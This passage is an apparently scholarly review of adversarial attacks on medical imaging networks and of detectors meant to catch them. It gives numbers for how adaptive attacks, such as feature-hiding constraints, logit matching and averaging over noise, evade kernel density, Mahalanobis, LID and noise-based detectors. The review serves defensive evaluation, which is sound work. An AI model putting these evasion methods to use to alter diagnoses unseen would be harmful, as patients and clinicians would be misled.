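Yao and colleagues first tested this on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and added brain scans in their 2023 study. They divided the 3,663 retinal photographs into those with any diabetic retinopathy and those with none. The 5,863 chest X-rays are either normal or show pneumonia. The 1,486 brain CT scans came from a partner hospital and show bleeding from one of four causes, such as an aneurysm or high blood pressure.

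They trained each diagnostic network on 80% of the images. From the other 20%, they discarded any images the network misdiagnosed, then used 70% of the remainder to train the detectors and 30% to test them. The test sets contained about 220 retinal photographs, 320 X-rays and 75 brain scans. The networks diagnosed accurately, with ResNet-50 reaching an AUC of 99.5% on the retinal photographs and 97.0% on the X-rays.

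The attacker in the main test knows the classifier's parameters but not which detector is in use. Some recent work on natural images uses a stronger attacker. *USAD* (2026), for example, describes a test in which the attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector, and computes perturbations that raise the classifier's error while lowering the detector's statistic.

An attacker who doesn't know the detector can still guess that it compares an image's features with those of clean images. Yao and colleagues therefore add what they call a hierarchical feature constraint to an existing attack. While the attack changes the diagnosis, the constraint keeps the image's features close to those the network normally computes for clean images of the false class. It applies at every layer, since a detector might examine any of them.

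Earlier attacks copied the features of a single "guide" image. Yao and colleagues argue that this approach is poorly suited to medical images, because two patients' images differ in their lesions and backgrounds, and a tiny perturbation can't reproduce all of another image's features. Moving an image's features towards a region where many clean images lie is easier than matching one of those images. But this requires a good supply of clean images, and in these experiments the attacker learned what normal features look like from the classifier's own training set. An attacker is less likely to have that access if the training images are a hospital's private records than if they are a public dataset.

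The table shows each detector's AUC, in percent, for detecting PGD attacks with a budget of 1/256, before and after the attacker added the second aim.

| Detector | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4 → 73.4 | 100 → 82.3 | 100 → 61.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 → 4.2 | 100 → 0.0 | 100 → 0.0 |
| LID | 99.6 → 73.2 | 100 → 49.1 | 100 → 49.3 |
| SVM on features | 99.8 → 23.1 | 100 → 5.8 | 100 → 75.5 |
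| Neural network on features | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 33.7 | not reported |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9 → 35.9 | 49.2 → 26.2 | 100 → 43.7 |

So the hope based on MNIST was wrong, at least for these images. The attacker changed the diagnosis in 99.5% of retinal photographs, 90.9% of X-rays and all the brain scans without needing a larger perturbation budget.

The share of attacks caught is more useful to a clinic than the AUC. With 10% of clean images wrongly flagged, the best detectors caught 35.5% of the hidden attacks on retinal photographs (LID), 50.5% on X-rays (kernel density) and 51.5% on brain scans (the SVM). Every other detector caught less than a quarter. If a clinic had happened to install the best detector for each type of image, roughly 64% of attempts on retinal photographs, 45% on X-rays and 49% on brain scans would have changed the diagnosis and passed detection.

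A clinic would have needed luck to choose the best detector against an attacker who adapted, because a different one did best on each type of image and the scores against standard PGD did not predict which. On X-rays, five of the six detectors had an AUC of 100% before the attacker adapted, but afterwards they caught between none and half of the attacks. Running several detectors together might help if they miss different attacks, but their false alarms would also add up.

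The same method hid other standard attacks, including CW. It also worked on VGG-16, and was more effective as the perturbation budget grew. A larger budget usually makes standard attacks easier to detect, but an attacker who is trying to avoid detection can use the extra budget to do so.

Yao and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10, with budgets about twice the minimum needed on each dataset (16/256 for CIFAR-10 and 1/256 for X-rays). On the photographs, the AUC fell to 76.4% for the Mahalanobis detector, 85.8% for the SVM and 80.7% for the neural network. On X-rays, the same three detectors fell to 0%, 16.7% and 31.8%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the sensitive features of medical networks give an attacker more room to manipulate them. If so, the sensitivity that makes careless attacks conspicuous would also help an attacker who plans for detection. However, LID ended up near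 50% on both kinds of image. Kernel density fits the explanation poorly, because its AUC fell much further on the photographs (to 24.0%) than on the X-rays (to 71.3%).

Saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds its pixel values, a practical obstacle for the attacker that remains untested. Standard attacks change most pixels by the maximum allowed amount, so rounding should have little effect on them. An attack that must also avoid detection may change more pixels by smaller amounts, and rounding could upset the balance between its two aims. Yao and colleagues don't describe testing saved and reloaded images.

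### Features that are too typical

An AUC of 0% means that the detector scores every attacked image as less suspicious than every clean one, so reversing the detector's rule would catch all the attacks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can push Mahalanobis scores below those of clean images, because it moves the features closer to the average of the clean data than the features of real images usually are.

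An image can be too close to average because real images vary in many ways at once. If clean images have, for example, 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, then the squared distance of a clean image from the centre is a sum of 100 terms that each average 1. This sum is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An attacked image with a squared distance of 40 would be more than four standard deviations below the usual value, and closer to the centre than almost any clean image. A detector that looks only for large distances would miss it.

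The obvious fix is a two-sided test, which flags images whose scores are unusually low or unusually high. A clinic that accepts 10% false alarms could allow 5% on each side. Standard attacks on medical images score so high that this test should still catch almost as many of them, and the hidden PGD attacks on X-rays and brain scans would all fall below the lower threshold.

The fix is less certain on retinal photographs. Reversing the Mahalanobis score would raise its AUC from 4.2% to 95.8%. If a clinic accepted false alarms on 10% of clean images and flagged only low original scores, that AUC would guarantee that it caught at least 58% of attacks. If it allowed low scores to cause false alarms on only 5% of clean images, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 16%, although the actual detection rate could be far higher.

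In other results, a two-sided test would have much less to detect. When Yao and colleagues added their second aim to CW instead of PGD, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 33.0% on retinal photographs and 22.4% on X-rays, or 67.0% and 77.6% if low scores are treated as the sign of an attack. LID's AUC of 49.1% on the X-rays would be even harder to exploit. Only 1.5% of the hidden attacks scored above the threshold that 10% of clean images exceed, so most seem to lie in the middle of the clean range, where neither threshold would catch them.

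An attacker who knew about the two-sided test could also stop at a typical distance from the centre instead of getting as close as possible. Carlini and Wagner used a similar approach against kernel density in 2017. Their attack stopped pushing a digit's density up once it was higher than that of half the training images. Nobody has shown that the medical attack could aim for the middle of the range on all the detectors at once, but an average distance is not obviously harder to reach than an unusually small one.

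The Mahalanobis results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The attack got past a one-sided rule, but on X-rays and brain scans the features it produced were still as easy to tell from clean ones as before. The kernel density and LID results are less dramatic but more worrying for a defender.

### Retraining the detector

Yao and colleagues trained their detectors on standard attacks and then tested them on hidden ones, so the SVM and the neural network had no hidden attacks to learn from. The logistic regression that combines the Mahalanobis scores from different layers had learned only to treat large distances as signs of an attack. With some labelled examples of hidden attacks, it could learn to treat small distances the same way, or at least some combination of distances.

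Retraining would therefore probably restore much of the detection at first, but the attacker could then target the retrained detector. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 experiments included such a detector, a classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class. It caught 98.5% of CW attacks on MNIST when the attacks targeted the original classifier. When they targeted the retrained network itself, every attack succeeded, with a perturbation only 10% larger.

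Training on more varied attacks doesn't always help either, as Lu, Chen and Yu found when they trained LID detectors on five levels of attack confidence at once. LID gives a detector only one number per layer, so there may be no rule that works for all the confidence levels. A neural network that takes the features directly as input has more information to learn from and might do better.

A defender could also train the detector repeatedly against attacks designed to evade its latest version. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes this training, and notes that most researchers still test detectors against attackers who know nothing about them. Medical Aegis, a defence for medical images, is also meant to withstand adaptive attacks.

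The 2023 results can't show how such a contest would end, because they cover only one exchange, in which the defenders chose their detectors and the attacker responded. Attackers often do respond last in practice, since they can compute a new image after a hospital installs its software. But a hospital can keep its detector secret and update it, and the attacker may get only a few tries before somebody investigates.

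### Comparison with other adaptive attacks

Yao and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones. Two copy a guide image, chosen at random or because its features are closest to those of the image under attack. The other two directly target the kernel density or LID score.

The table below leaves out two rows of that comparison, the closest guide on retinal photographs and a random guide on chest X-rays, because they have the same five AUCs: 77.0, 64.0, 91.0, 13.0 and 79.3. Different methods on different images are very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on five detectors, so this is almost certainly a copying error. It appears in the preprint, the 2021 conference paper and the 2023 extended study, and nothing in them shows which row is the original. All the attacks used BIM with a budget of 1/256, and the detector columns are AUCs in percent.

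| Images | Attack | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | LID | SVM | Neural network | Diagnosis changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal | Random guide | 75.1 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 48.2 | 93.7 | 100% |
| | Aimed at kernel density | 51.6 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 45.3 | 95.0 | 100% |
| | Aimed at LID | 87.6 | 85.4 | 93.4 | 61.2 | 96.2 | 95.9% |
| | Yao and colleagues | 74.2 | 6.4 | 78.3 | 28.6 | 60.0 | 99.5% |
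| Chest | Closest guide | 80.1 | 38.3 | 71.3 | 9.0 | 87.7 | 53.1% |
| | Aimed at kernel density | 58.2 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 15.3 | 95.6 | 100% |
| | Aimed at LID | 84.0 | 66.6 | 77.1 | 28.6 | 96.6 | 70.9% |
| | Yao and colleagues | 70.8 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 16.7 | 32.6 | 95.8% |

The new method is the best overall, and it alone made the neural-network detector much less accurate. But the attack aimed at kernel density evaded that detector better than the new method did, for both kinds of image. An attacker who knows which detector a clinic uses can therefore do better than the general method, so the kernel density scores of 73.4% and 82.3% in the main test probably overstate how well the detector would do against such an attacker.

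The attack aimed at LID did surprisingly badly. On both retinal photographs and X-rays, LID had a higher AUC against this attack than against the one aimed at kernel density. The LID attack was probably hard to optimise or badly tuned, the problem Carlini and Wagner ran into with dropout. A better attack on LID might well exist, so the comparison can't show that the new method is close to the best possible.

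The published figures contain at least one more mistake. For a momentum-based attack on chest X-rays, the 2023 study reports that after evasion the SVM had an AUC of 8.9% and caught 46.7% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. A detector that catches that many attacks at that rate must have an AUC of at least 42%. The main finding doesn't depend on any of these entries, since it holds across several attacks, detectors and datasets, but small differences between individual scores are not very reliable.

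### When the attacker doesn't know the network

If a hospital keeps its network's parameters private, an attacker has to train a surrogate network and hope that the attack transfers. Evasion of the detector should transfer less easily than the wrong diagnosis, because evasion depends on many features in many layers, and two networks can reach the same diagnosis through different features.

Yao and colleagues tested this with surrogates of the same design as the target network. They used a budget of 4/256, four times that of the main test. The table shows AUCs in percent for standard BIM and then for BIM with the second aim, along with the share of attacks that changed the target's diagnosis.

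| Images and network | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | LID | SVM | Neural network | Diagnosis changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal, ResNet-50 | 98.7 → 78.0 | 100 → 9.1 | 99.5 → 68.0 | 92.1 → 16.9 | 100 → 43.8 | 83.2 → 68.2 |
| Retinal, VGG-16 | 72.3 → 50.9 | 89.6 → 18.2 | 81.5 → 64.6 | 48.1 → 28.8 | 95.2 → 16.7 | 88.6 → 73.2 |
| Chest, ResNet-50 | 92.6 → 89.4 | 95.4 → 85.9 | 79.5 → 71.5 | 24.1 → 11.4 | 99.5 → 79.5 | 85.8 → 76.4 |
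| Chest, VGG-16 | 46.4 → 34.6 | 89.2 → 8.6 | 81.3 → 49.4 | 73.6 → 41.3 | 98.5 → 69.5 | 98.3 → 88.9 |

On chest X-rays with ResNet-50, the evasion mostly failed. The Mahalanobis detector kept an AUC of 85.9% and the kernel density detector kept 89.4%, although the SVM had already failed against the standard attack. When the attacker knew the parameters, BIM with the second aim had reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUC to 0% on the same images and network design, with a quarter of the budget.

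In the other three cases, Mahalanobis fell below 20%, though a two-sided test might recover some of that. On retinal photographs with ResNet-50, the detectors seem to have gained almost no protection from the attacker not knowing the parameters. There is no obvious reason why chest X-rays with ResNet-50 should be the exception, and the result could be due to how one surrogate happened to train. Repeating the test with several surrogates for each target would show whether the protection is real.

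In all four cases, the share of attacks that changed the diagnosis fell by 9 to 15 percentage points when the attacks were designed to avoid detection. That might matter to an attacker who has only one image to submit, but probably not to one who can try many.

Yao and colleagues also trained the surrogates on the same images as the target networks, which a real attacker might not have. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker and the defender separate halves of MNIST. Attacks on an undefended classifier transferred 98% of the time, with an average perturbation of 5.1. Against a classifier retrained to recognise attacks, they transferred just as often, with a perturbation of 5.3. An attacker with full knowledge needed a perturbation of only about 2, so not knowing the parameters made the attack much harder, but the detector added almost no difficulty. An attacker who knew the classifier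 and had just 5% of the training data could evade the kernel density detector with no extra distortion.

Some detectors miss transferred attacks even when the attacker makes no effort to hide them. Lu, Chen and Yu created adversarial images using one set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on another set protected by LID. They trained each detector on images from the same attack, at the same confidence, made against the target network. With high-confidence CW attacks ($\kappa = 40$), LID caught 36.3% of the transferred images on MNIST and 17.7% on CIFAR-10.

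The CIFAR-10 figure makes LID look worse than it was, because the target network still classified 84.5% of those images correctly without any detector, and missing a failed attack does no harm. The other published rates imply that LID missed about 62% of the attacks that did fool the CIFAR-10 network and about 65% of those that fooled the MNIST network. When the attacks were made with the target network itself, LID missed about 60% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on MNIST. So LID does fail on images made with another model, but on CIFAR-10 it fails about as often on confident attacks made with the target.

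These results also suggest caution about the medical AUCs. In the direct tests by Lu, Chen and Yu, a LID detector with an AUC of 82.9% caught only 40% of attacks. Yao and colleagues report AUCs but no catch rates for their surrogate test, so even the detectors with AUCs of 85.9% and 89.4% on chest X-rays could miss many attacks at a false alarm rate a clinic would accept.

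## The case that detection can be made to hold

Researchers have tried to make detection on medical images more robust by hardening the classifier, by reading the network's early layers and by adding random noise to the image. All three approaches have high published detection rates. Only the second, a system called Medical Aegis, was tested against attackers who knew about the detector, and there are reasons to doubt that those attackers were as strong as possible.

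### What a convincing test requires

A defence's designers usually have to attack it themselves, and they can easily do it badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Nearly all of the defences had seemed to survive an adaptive attack in their original papers, but the team got past all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used.

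Some of the original attacks used a loss that was hard to optimise, often because it added several goals together. Others used a loss that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. Designers also tested new defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without adapting those attacks to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that reusing attacks this way can't establish robustness, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A new medical detector that catches the feature-hiding attack from the previous section has therefore passed only a basic test, and its designers still need to look for the attack it is least able to detect.

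Medical detectors have no common test of this kind. Dong and colleagues say that studies of medical defences use such different settings that their results are hard to compare, and their own benchmark covers only adversarial training.

### Hardening the classifier as well

In *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) observe that some attacked images have features far from those of clean images and some don't. They use a detector for the distant ones and a hardened classifier for the rest.

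The detector fits a mixture of Gaussians to the penultimate-layer features of each class, using only clean images. It rejects any image whose features fall in a low-density region. The classifier uses adversarial training. Because labelled medical images are scarce, it also trains on attacked versions of unlabelled images, using its own diagnosis of each image as the label.

Li and colleagues tested this on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They used 4,000 labelled scans for training, 1,000 unlabelled scans and 1,000 for testing, spread evenly over four classes. They attacked a ResNet-18 using PGD with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. They measured "risk" by counting three kinds of error: clean scans that the system misdiagnosed, clean scans that it rejected, and attacked scans that it accepted and misdiagnosed. Their figures are consistent with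 dividing the total by 1,000, in which case the risk can exceed 1.

| Training method | Correct under attack, no detector | Risk without detector | Risk with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.5% | 0.965 | 0.892 |
| Loss that separates the classes more widely | 0.3% | 1.057 | 0.713 |
| Adversarial training, labelled scans only | 42% | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| Adversarial training, with unlabelled scans | 86.4% | 0.223 | 0.215 |
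| The same network, budget doubled to 0.01 | 17.5% | 0.912 | 0.450 |

At the smaller budget, nearly all the protection came from the classifier. Adding the detector to the best network lowered the risk by only 0.008, meaning the harmful attacks it caught outnumbered the correctly diagnosed clean scans it rejected by about eight. At the doubled budget, the hardened classifier mostly failed, and the detector prevented about half of the errors.

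The small gain is hard to reconcile with the detector's main reported score of 0.973, the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores the share of images that belong to the class being detected. The test had 136 harmful attacks and 1,000 clean scans, so guessing would score 0.12 if that class was the attacks and 0.88 if it was the clean scans. Li and colleagues don't say which they chose. If they chose the attacks, a sensible threshold should have cut the risk by roughly 0.1. If they chose the clean scans, 0.973 is much less impressive, and part of the improvement over ordinary training (0.852) comes from having fewer successful attacks to find.

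All the attacks targeted only the classifier. The Gaussian density has a usable gradient, so an attacker could add it to the loss, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The combination might resist this attack better than a detector alone, because hiding from the detector requires giving a diseased scan the features of a healthy one, and Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained networks make such imitation difficult. But this network trained only on single-step attacks with budgets of up to 0.003, and its accuracy collapsed at 0.01, so any such protection probably wouldn't extend far.

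### Looking for traces in the early layers

In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) describe a defence against the feature-hiding attack they had helped to develop. They repeated their stress test on retinal photographs with a budget of 4/256, this time comparing layers at different depths of a ResNet-50. The table shows how far an attacker could raise the average activation, with and without JPEG compression.

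| Position in the network | No compression | JPEG quality 90 | JPEG quality 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | +7% | +0.3% | −0.5% |
| 4th | +32% | +14% | +5% |
| 10th | +73% | +26% | +6% |
| 15th | +210% | +92% | +30% |
| Penultimate layer | +481% | +199% | +54% |

An attacker has far less control over a classifier's early layers than over its late ones, and compression reduces that control in every layer. Medical Aegis uses both facts. Its first stage, Cushion, compresses every image at JPEG quality 80 to remove fine detail that a perturbation could use. Its second stage, Shield, is a set of small neural networks, one for each diagnosis, that take features from four depths of the classifier as input. If the classifier diagnoses disease, the "disease" Shield accepts or rejects the image.

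Each Shield trains against an attacker who knows it completely. The attacker perturbs images of other classes to raise the Shield's score for "clean", while the Shield learns to reject them. The perturbation limit grows from 1/256 to 16/256 over 25 passes through the data.

Compression is especially risky in medicine because, as Dong and colleagues warn, a diagnosis may depend on a few easily lost pixels. Here, compression at quality 80 lowered the diagnostic score of a VGG-16 network only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

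Cushion also improved the older detectors a little. On retinal photographs, it raised the share of hidden PGD attacks that LID caught from 43.5% to 69.3%, at a 10% false-alarm rate. Even with Cushion, kernel density caught only 10.7%. Shield caught 97.8% without Cushion and 100% with it.

Yao and colleagues then tried several adaptive attacks with a budget of 16/256. One copies the features of a clean image, one is the feature-hiding attack, and one directly targets both the classifier and Shield, with full knowledge of their parameters. They also ran the direct attack with steps that shrink towards the end, which is meant to make it stronger. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker computes gradients as though compression left the image unchanged. The AUCs, in percent, were:

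| Images and network | Defence | Feature copying | Feature hiding | Direct | Direct, shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal, ResNet-50 | Shield | 97.6 | 97.7 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| | Medical Aegis | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Retinal, VGG-16 | Shield | 97.5 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| | Medical Aegis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chest, ResNet-50 | Shield | 97.8 | 96.8 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| | Medical Aegis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
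| Chest, VGG-16 | Shield | 98.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| | Medical Aegis | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

This is by far the best result for any medical detector under adaptive attack. Yao and colleagues also tested the idea behind it by training a Shield on just one layer of VGG-16. The direct attack reduced its AUC to 36.2% or 41.9% when the layer was deep, but only to 99.9% or 97.8% when it was shallow, so most of the protection does seem to come from the early layers.

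There are several reasons to doubt the near-perfect scores. The "stronger" direct attack was slightly less effective than the plain one in all four tests of Shield alone, which suggests that neither attack had found the best perturbation available. The direct attack also adds its two goals into a single loss, which often caused trouble in the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. As described, the attack lowers Shield's score for "clean", which would make an image more suspicious. This is probably an error in the text, because the direct attack did lower the AUC, but someone should check the code.

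Tramèr and colleagues had already broken a closely related design, a set of adversarially trained detectors with one for each CIFAR-10 class. It handled 30% of images safely, with 5% false alarms, under its designers' own adaptive attack. A better loss reduced that to 11%. The original loss was inefficient because it raised the scores of detectors for several wrong classes at once, which can't happen in a two-class diagnosis. Tramèr and colleagues avoided mixing goals by working in stages, first changing the classifier's answer and then attacking only the relevant detector. Medical Aegis should be tested against the same staged attack.

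The large budget may have hurt the attacker as well. A budget of 16/256 is about 32 times what a standard attack needs on chest X-rays, and the adaptive attacks started from a random point. If they drew that point from the whole permitted range, the average pixel started about eight brightness levels from its original value. The attack would then have had to remove this noise before the early layers could look normal. An attack that started from the clean image with a budget of 1/256 or 2/256 might leave a fainter trace.

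One result fits this suspicion. The $L_2$ version of CW is designed to keep the perturbation small, and Medical Aegis had its lowest AUCs against it on retinal photographs, 92.3% with ResNet-50 and 93.6% with VGG-16. Shield alone did better, at 97.7% and 97.0%. Yao and colleagues guess that Shield has become too specialised in adaptive attacks. Compression may also have erased some of these faint perturbations, so some of the images that Medical Aegis missed may have been harmless. The tables don't give the share of attacks that still changed the diagnosis, so it isn't possible to tell.

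### Adding noise and watching the answer

The noise test by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska ignores the features and measures how far random noise moves the network's output. They add the noise eight times and take the median result. The alarm threshold is

$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

where $t$ is the change that the same noise causes on clean images. If those changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 95% of clean images stay within the threshold.

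Averaged over three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the test caught 94.8% of attacked images with a 3.0% false alarm rate. Those averages exclude failed attacks, while the 86.1% for the ResNet on chest X-rays includes them. A bigger concern is that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska seem to have chosen the noise strength based on its results on the test images.

They also report catching 98.0% of attacks on the X-rays that the network had originally diagnosed with confidence, and suggest that a clinic could ignore uncertain diagnoses. But they selected those X-rays by comparing the network's output on the unattacked image with the correct label, and a clinic that receives an attacked image has neither.

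Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say the method works because the noise disrupts the faint perturbation while barely affecting the picture. This can't be the whole explanation, because if a network's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, random noise would be as likely to raise it as to lower it, and the perturbation's effect would remain intact on average. Noise can consistently restore the original diagnosis only if the attacked image lies in a small pocket of the wrong class, close to a curved boundary.

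The attacks in this study made that likely, because they stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. Suppose an attack lowers a diseased image's score until the network gives disease a probability of 48%, and noise then raises the score by 1. The probability jumps to about 71%. If the attack had continued until the probability was 0.03%, the same rise would move it to only 0.09%, and the noise test would detect almost no change.

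Noise tests and feature tests may catch different attacks, but this is an inference that these studies did not test on medical images. A noise test should catch images that have only just crossed the decision boundary, while feature tests such as kernel density should do best on images that have gone far past it. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same split among standard attacks on natural images. Attacks that minimise the perturbation produce images unusually close to the boundary, while those that use their whole perturbation budget produce images that the model classifies with unusually high confidence.

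It is tempting to run both tests, but an attacker can aim for the space between them. *The Odds Are Odd*, a 2019 detector for natural images, compared a network's logits before and after adding noise, and penalised images that were either too sensitive to noise or too confident. Its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ with the same logits:

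$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits. The classifier is about as confident on the resulting image as on an ordinary one. Every attack fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over many random draws of the noise, the detector caught none.

They also broke the detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, which combines a noise test with a count of the steps needed to reach the decision boundary. They made an adversarial example that the network misclassified with very high confidence, then moved it back towards the original image until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

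The 2026 medical test uses only the network's output, so the same two changes should work well against it. The attacker would aim for a typical level of confidence instead of stopping at the boundary, and would average the gradient over noisy copies. This might require a perturbation larger than 0.01, the maximum in the study's FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks, because the noise is stronger than that. The study reports no such attack.

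### Other recent defences

MedRDF, an earlier medical method, used noise to correct a diagnosis instead of rejecting the image. According to *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, it makes noisy copies of an image, has the network diagnose each one and takes a majority vote. It also provides a measure of how much to trust the result. Attacks that account for randomness threaten this method too.

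Recent work adds little evidence on whether detectors for medical images withstand adaptive attacks. *Secure yet fragile* (2026) tests two defences for medical models that process both images and text, but neither is a detector. It uses the same attacks on the defended and undefended models, which makes the before-and-after comparison fair but doesn't meet the standard set by Tramèr and colleagues, which requires attacks designed for each defence.

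Outside medicine, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates its detector against attackers who know about it. It also trains the detector on PGD and tests it on other attacks, with separate images for each. Medical studies could copy that design.

### What a robust detector would imply

Even a careful adaptive attack can miss a weakness, so it helps to have a way of judging claims about a detector that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides one by proving that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

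The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either gives a diagnosis or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it diagnoses $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either diagnoses it correctly or rejects it. The system's robust error is the share of clean images for which this fails. By the theorem, if a system has robust error $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, one can build a classifier that never rejects an image and has robust error of at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier's error on clean images is no higher than the original system's.

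The new classifier runs the system on the image it receives, $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the system's diagnosis. Otherwise, it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image $x'$ that the system accepts, and returns the system's diagnosis for $x'$.

To see why this works, suppose that an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search is bound to find something, because $x$ itself is within reach and the system accepts it. It may find a different image first, but by the triangle inequality that image can't be far from $x$:

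$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The system is robust on $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$, so any diagnosis it gives for $x'$ must be correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long in practice, so Tramèr calls the classifier inefficient. Even an impractical classifier could be reason to doubt the detector, because it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, not of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. If a simple detector implies a classifier far better than any that specialists have trained, the detector's tests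 were probably too weak.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied an implausibly good classifier. Three of the 12 are the original versions of detectors used in the medical studies.

| Detector | Images | Distance $\epsilon$ | Accuracy the results imply at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 ($L_2$) | at least 99% | 72% |
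| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 81% | 59% |

A detector can pass this check and still be weak. The detector in *The Odds Are Odd* passed, with an implied accuracy of at least 66% at a distance where the best classifier reached 79%, but the logit-matching attack evaded it completely.

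The check gives different results for the two most recent medical detectors. Tramèr adds the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the robust error. For the noise test on chest X-rays with a ResNet, the three rates are about 3%, 1% and 6%. If the attacks were the worst possible at a budget of 0.01, these rates would imply a classifier about 90% accurate at 0.005. Li and colleagues' hardened network was 86.4% accurate at that budget, although on a different kind of image. The claim is therefore plausible, mainly because the perturbations are so small, but only an adaptive attack can show whether it is true.

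Medical Aegis implies much more. On chest X-rays with ResNet-50, it reached an AUC of 100% against every attack in the study, including the adaptive ones at 16/256. An AUC normally isn't enough for this calculation, but 100% means that some threshold separates all the clean images from all the attacked ones. If that held for all attacks, it would imply a classifier about as accurate at 8/256 as on clean X-rays. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers in 2021 reached 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. Pneumonia is a two-way decision and may be easier to make robust than a choice among ten kinds of object, but Yao and colleagues don't claim any such advance in classification. Training a classifier adversarially on the same X-rays at 8/256 would be an easy way to see how surprising the claim is.

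Tramèr also proves the reverse. A classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ can serve as a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects any image that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of another image it would diagnose differently. So a hospital that managed to train a network robust to changes of 2/256 could in principle detect attacks of up to 4/256. The detector would also raise false alarms, because it would reject clean images that lie too close to a decision boundary.

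Defences with mathematical guarantees suggest that detection currently at most about doubles the perturbation size a defence can withstand. On CIFAR-10, one guaranteed classifier handles 39% of images correctly for perturbations up to 4/255, and a guaranteed detector handles 37% for perturbations up to 8/255.

The theorem covers only perturbations whose size obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't extend to attacks that replace a patch of the image, whose size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that their noise test would also do worse against patches, but they expect a person to notice a patch on a medical scan.

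## What detectability means for the claim that medical models are especially vulnerable

The claim that medical models are especially vulnerable combines an argument about the health system with one about the networks. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) made both arguments in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, where they wrote that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible" to adversarial attacks. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) then brought the issue to a wider audience with *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, published in *Science*.

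The argument about the health system is mostly about money. The 2018 preprint cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and predicts that insurers will start to require an algorithm's confirmation before they pay for some treatments. The argument about the networks is partly that medical images are highly standardised, so an attack doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or angle, as an attack on a self-driving car would. Standardisation is also one of the main explanations for how well detectors work on medical images, so it may make attacks both easier to carry out and easier to detect.

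Finlayson and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 0.02 to attack ResNet-50 networks that detect retinal disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three tasks. When the attacks came from a surrogate model, accuracy was 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on dermoscopy images. These results show that medical networks are vulnerable, but they don't show that medical networks are unusually vulnerable, because the researchers didn't attack a network for natural images.

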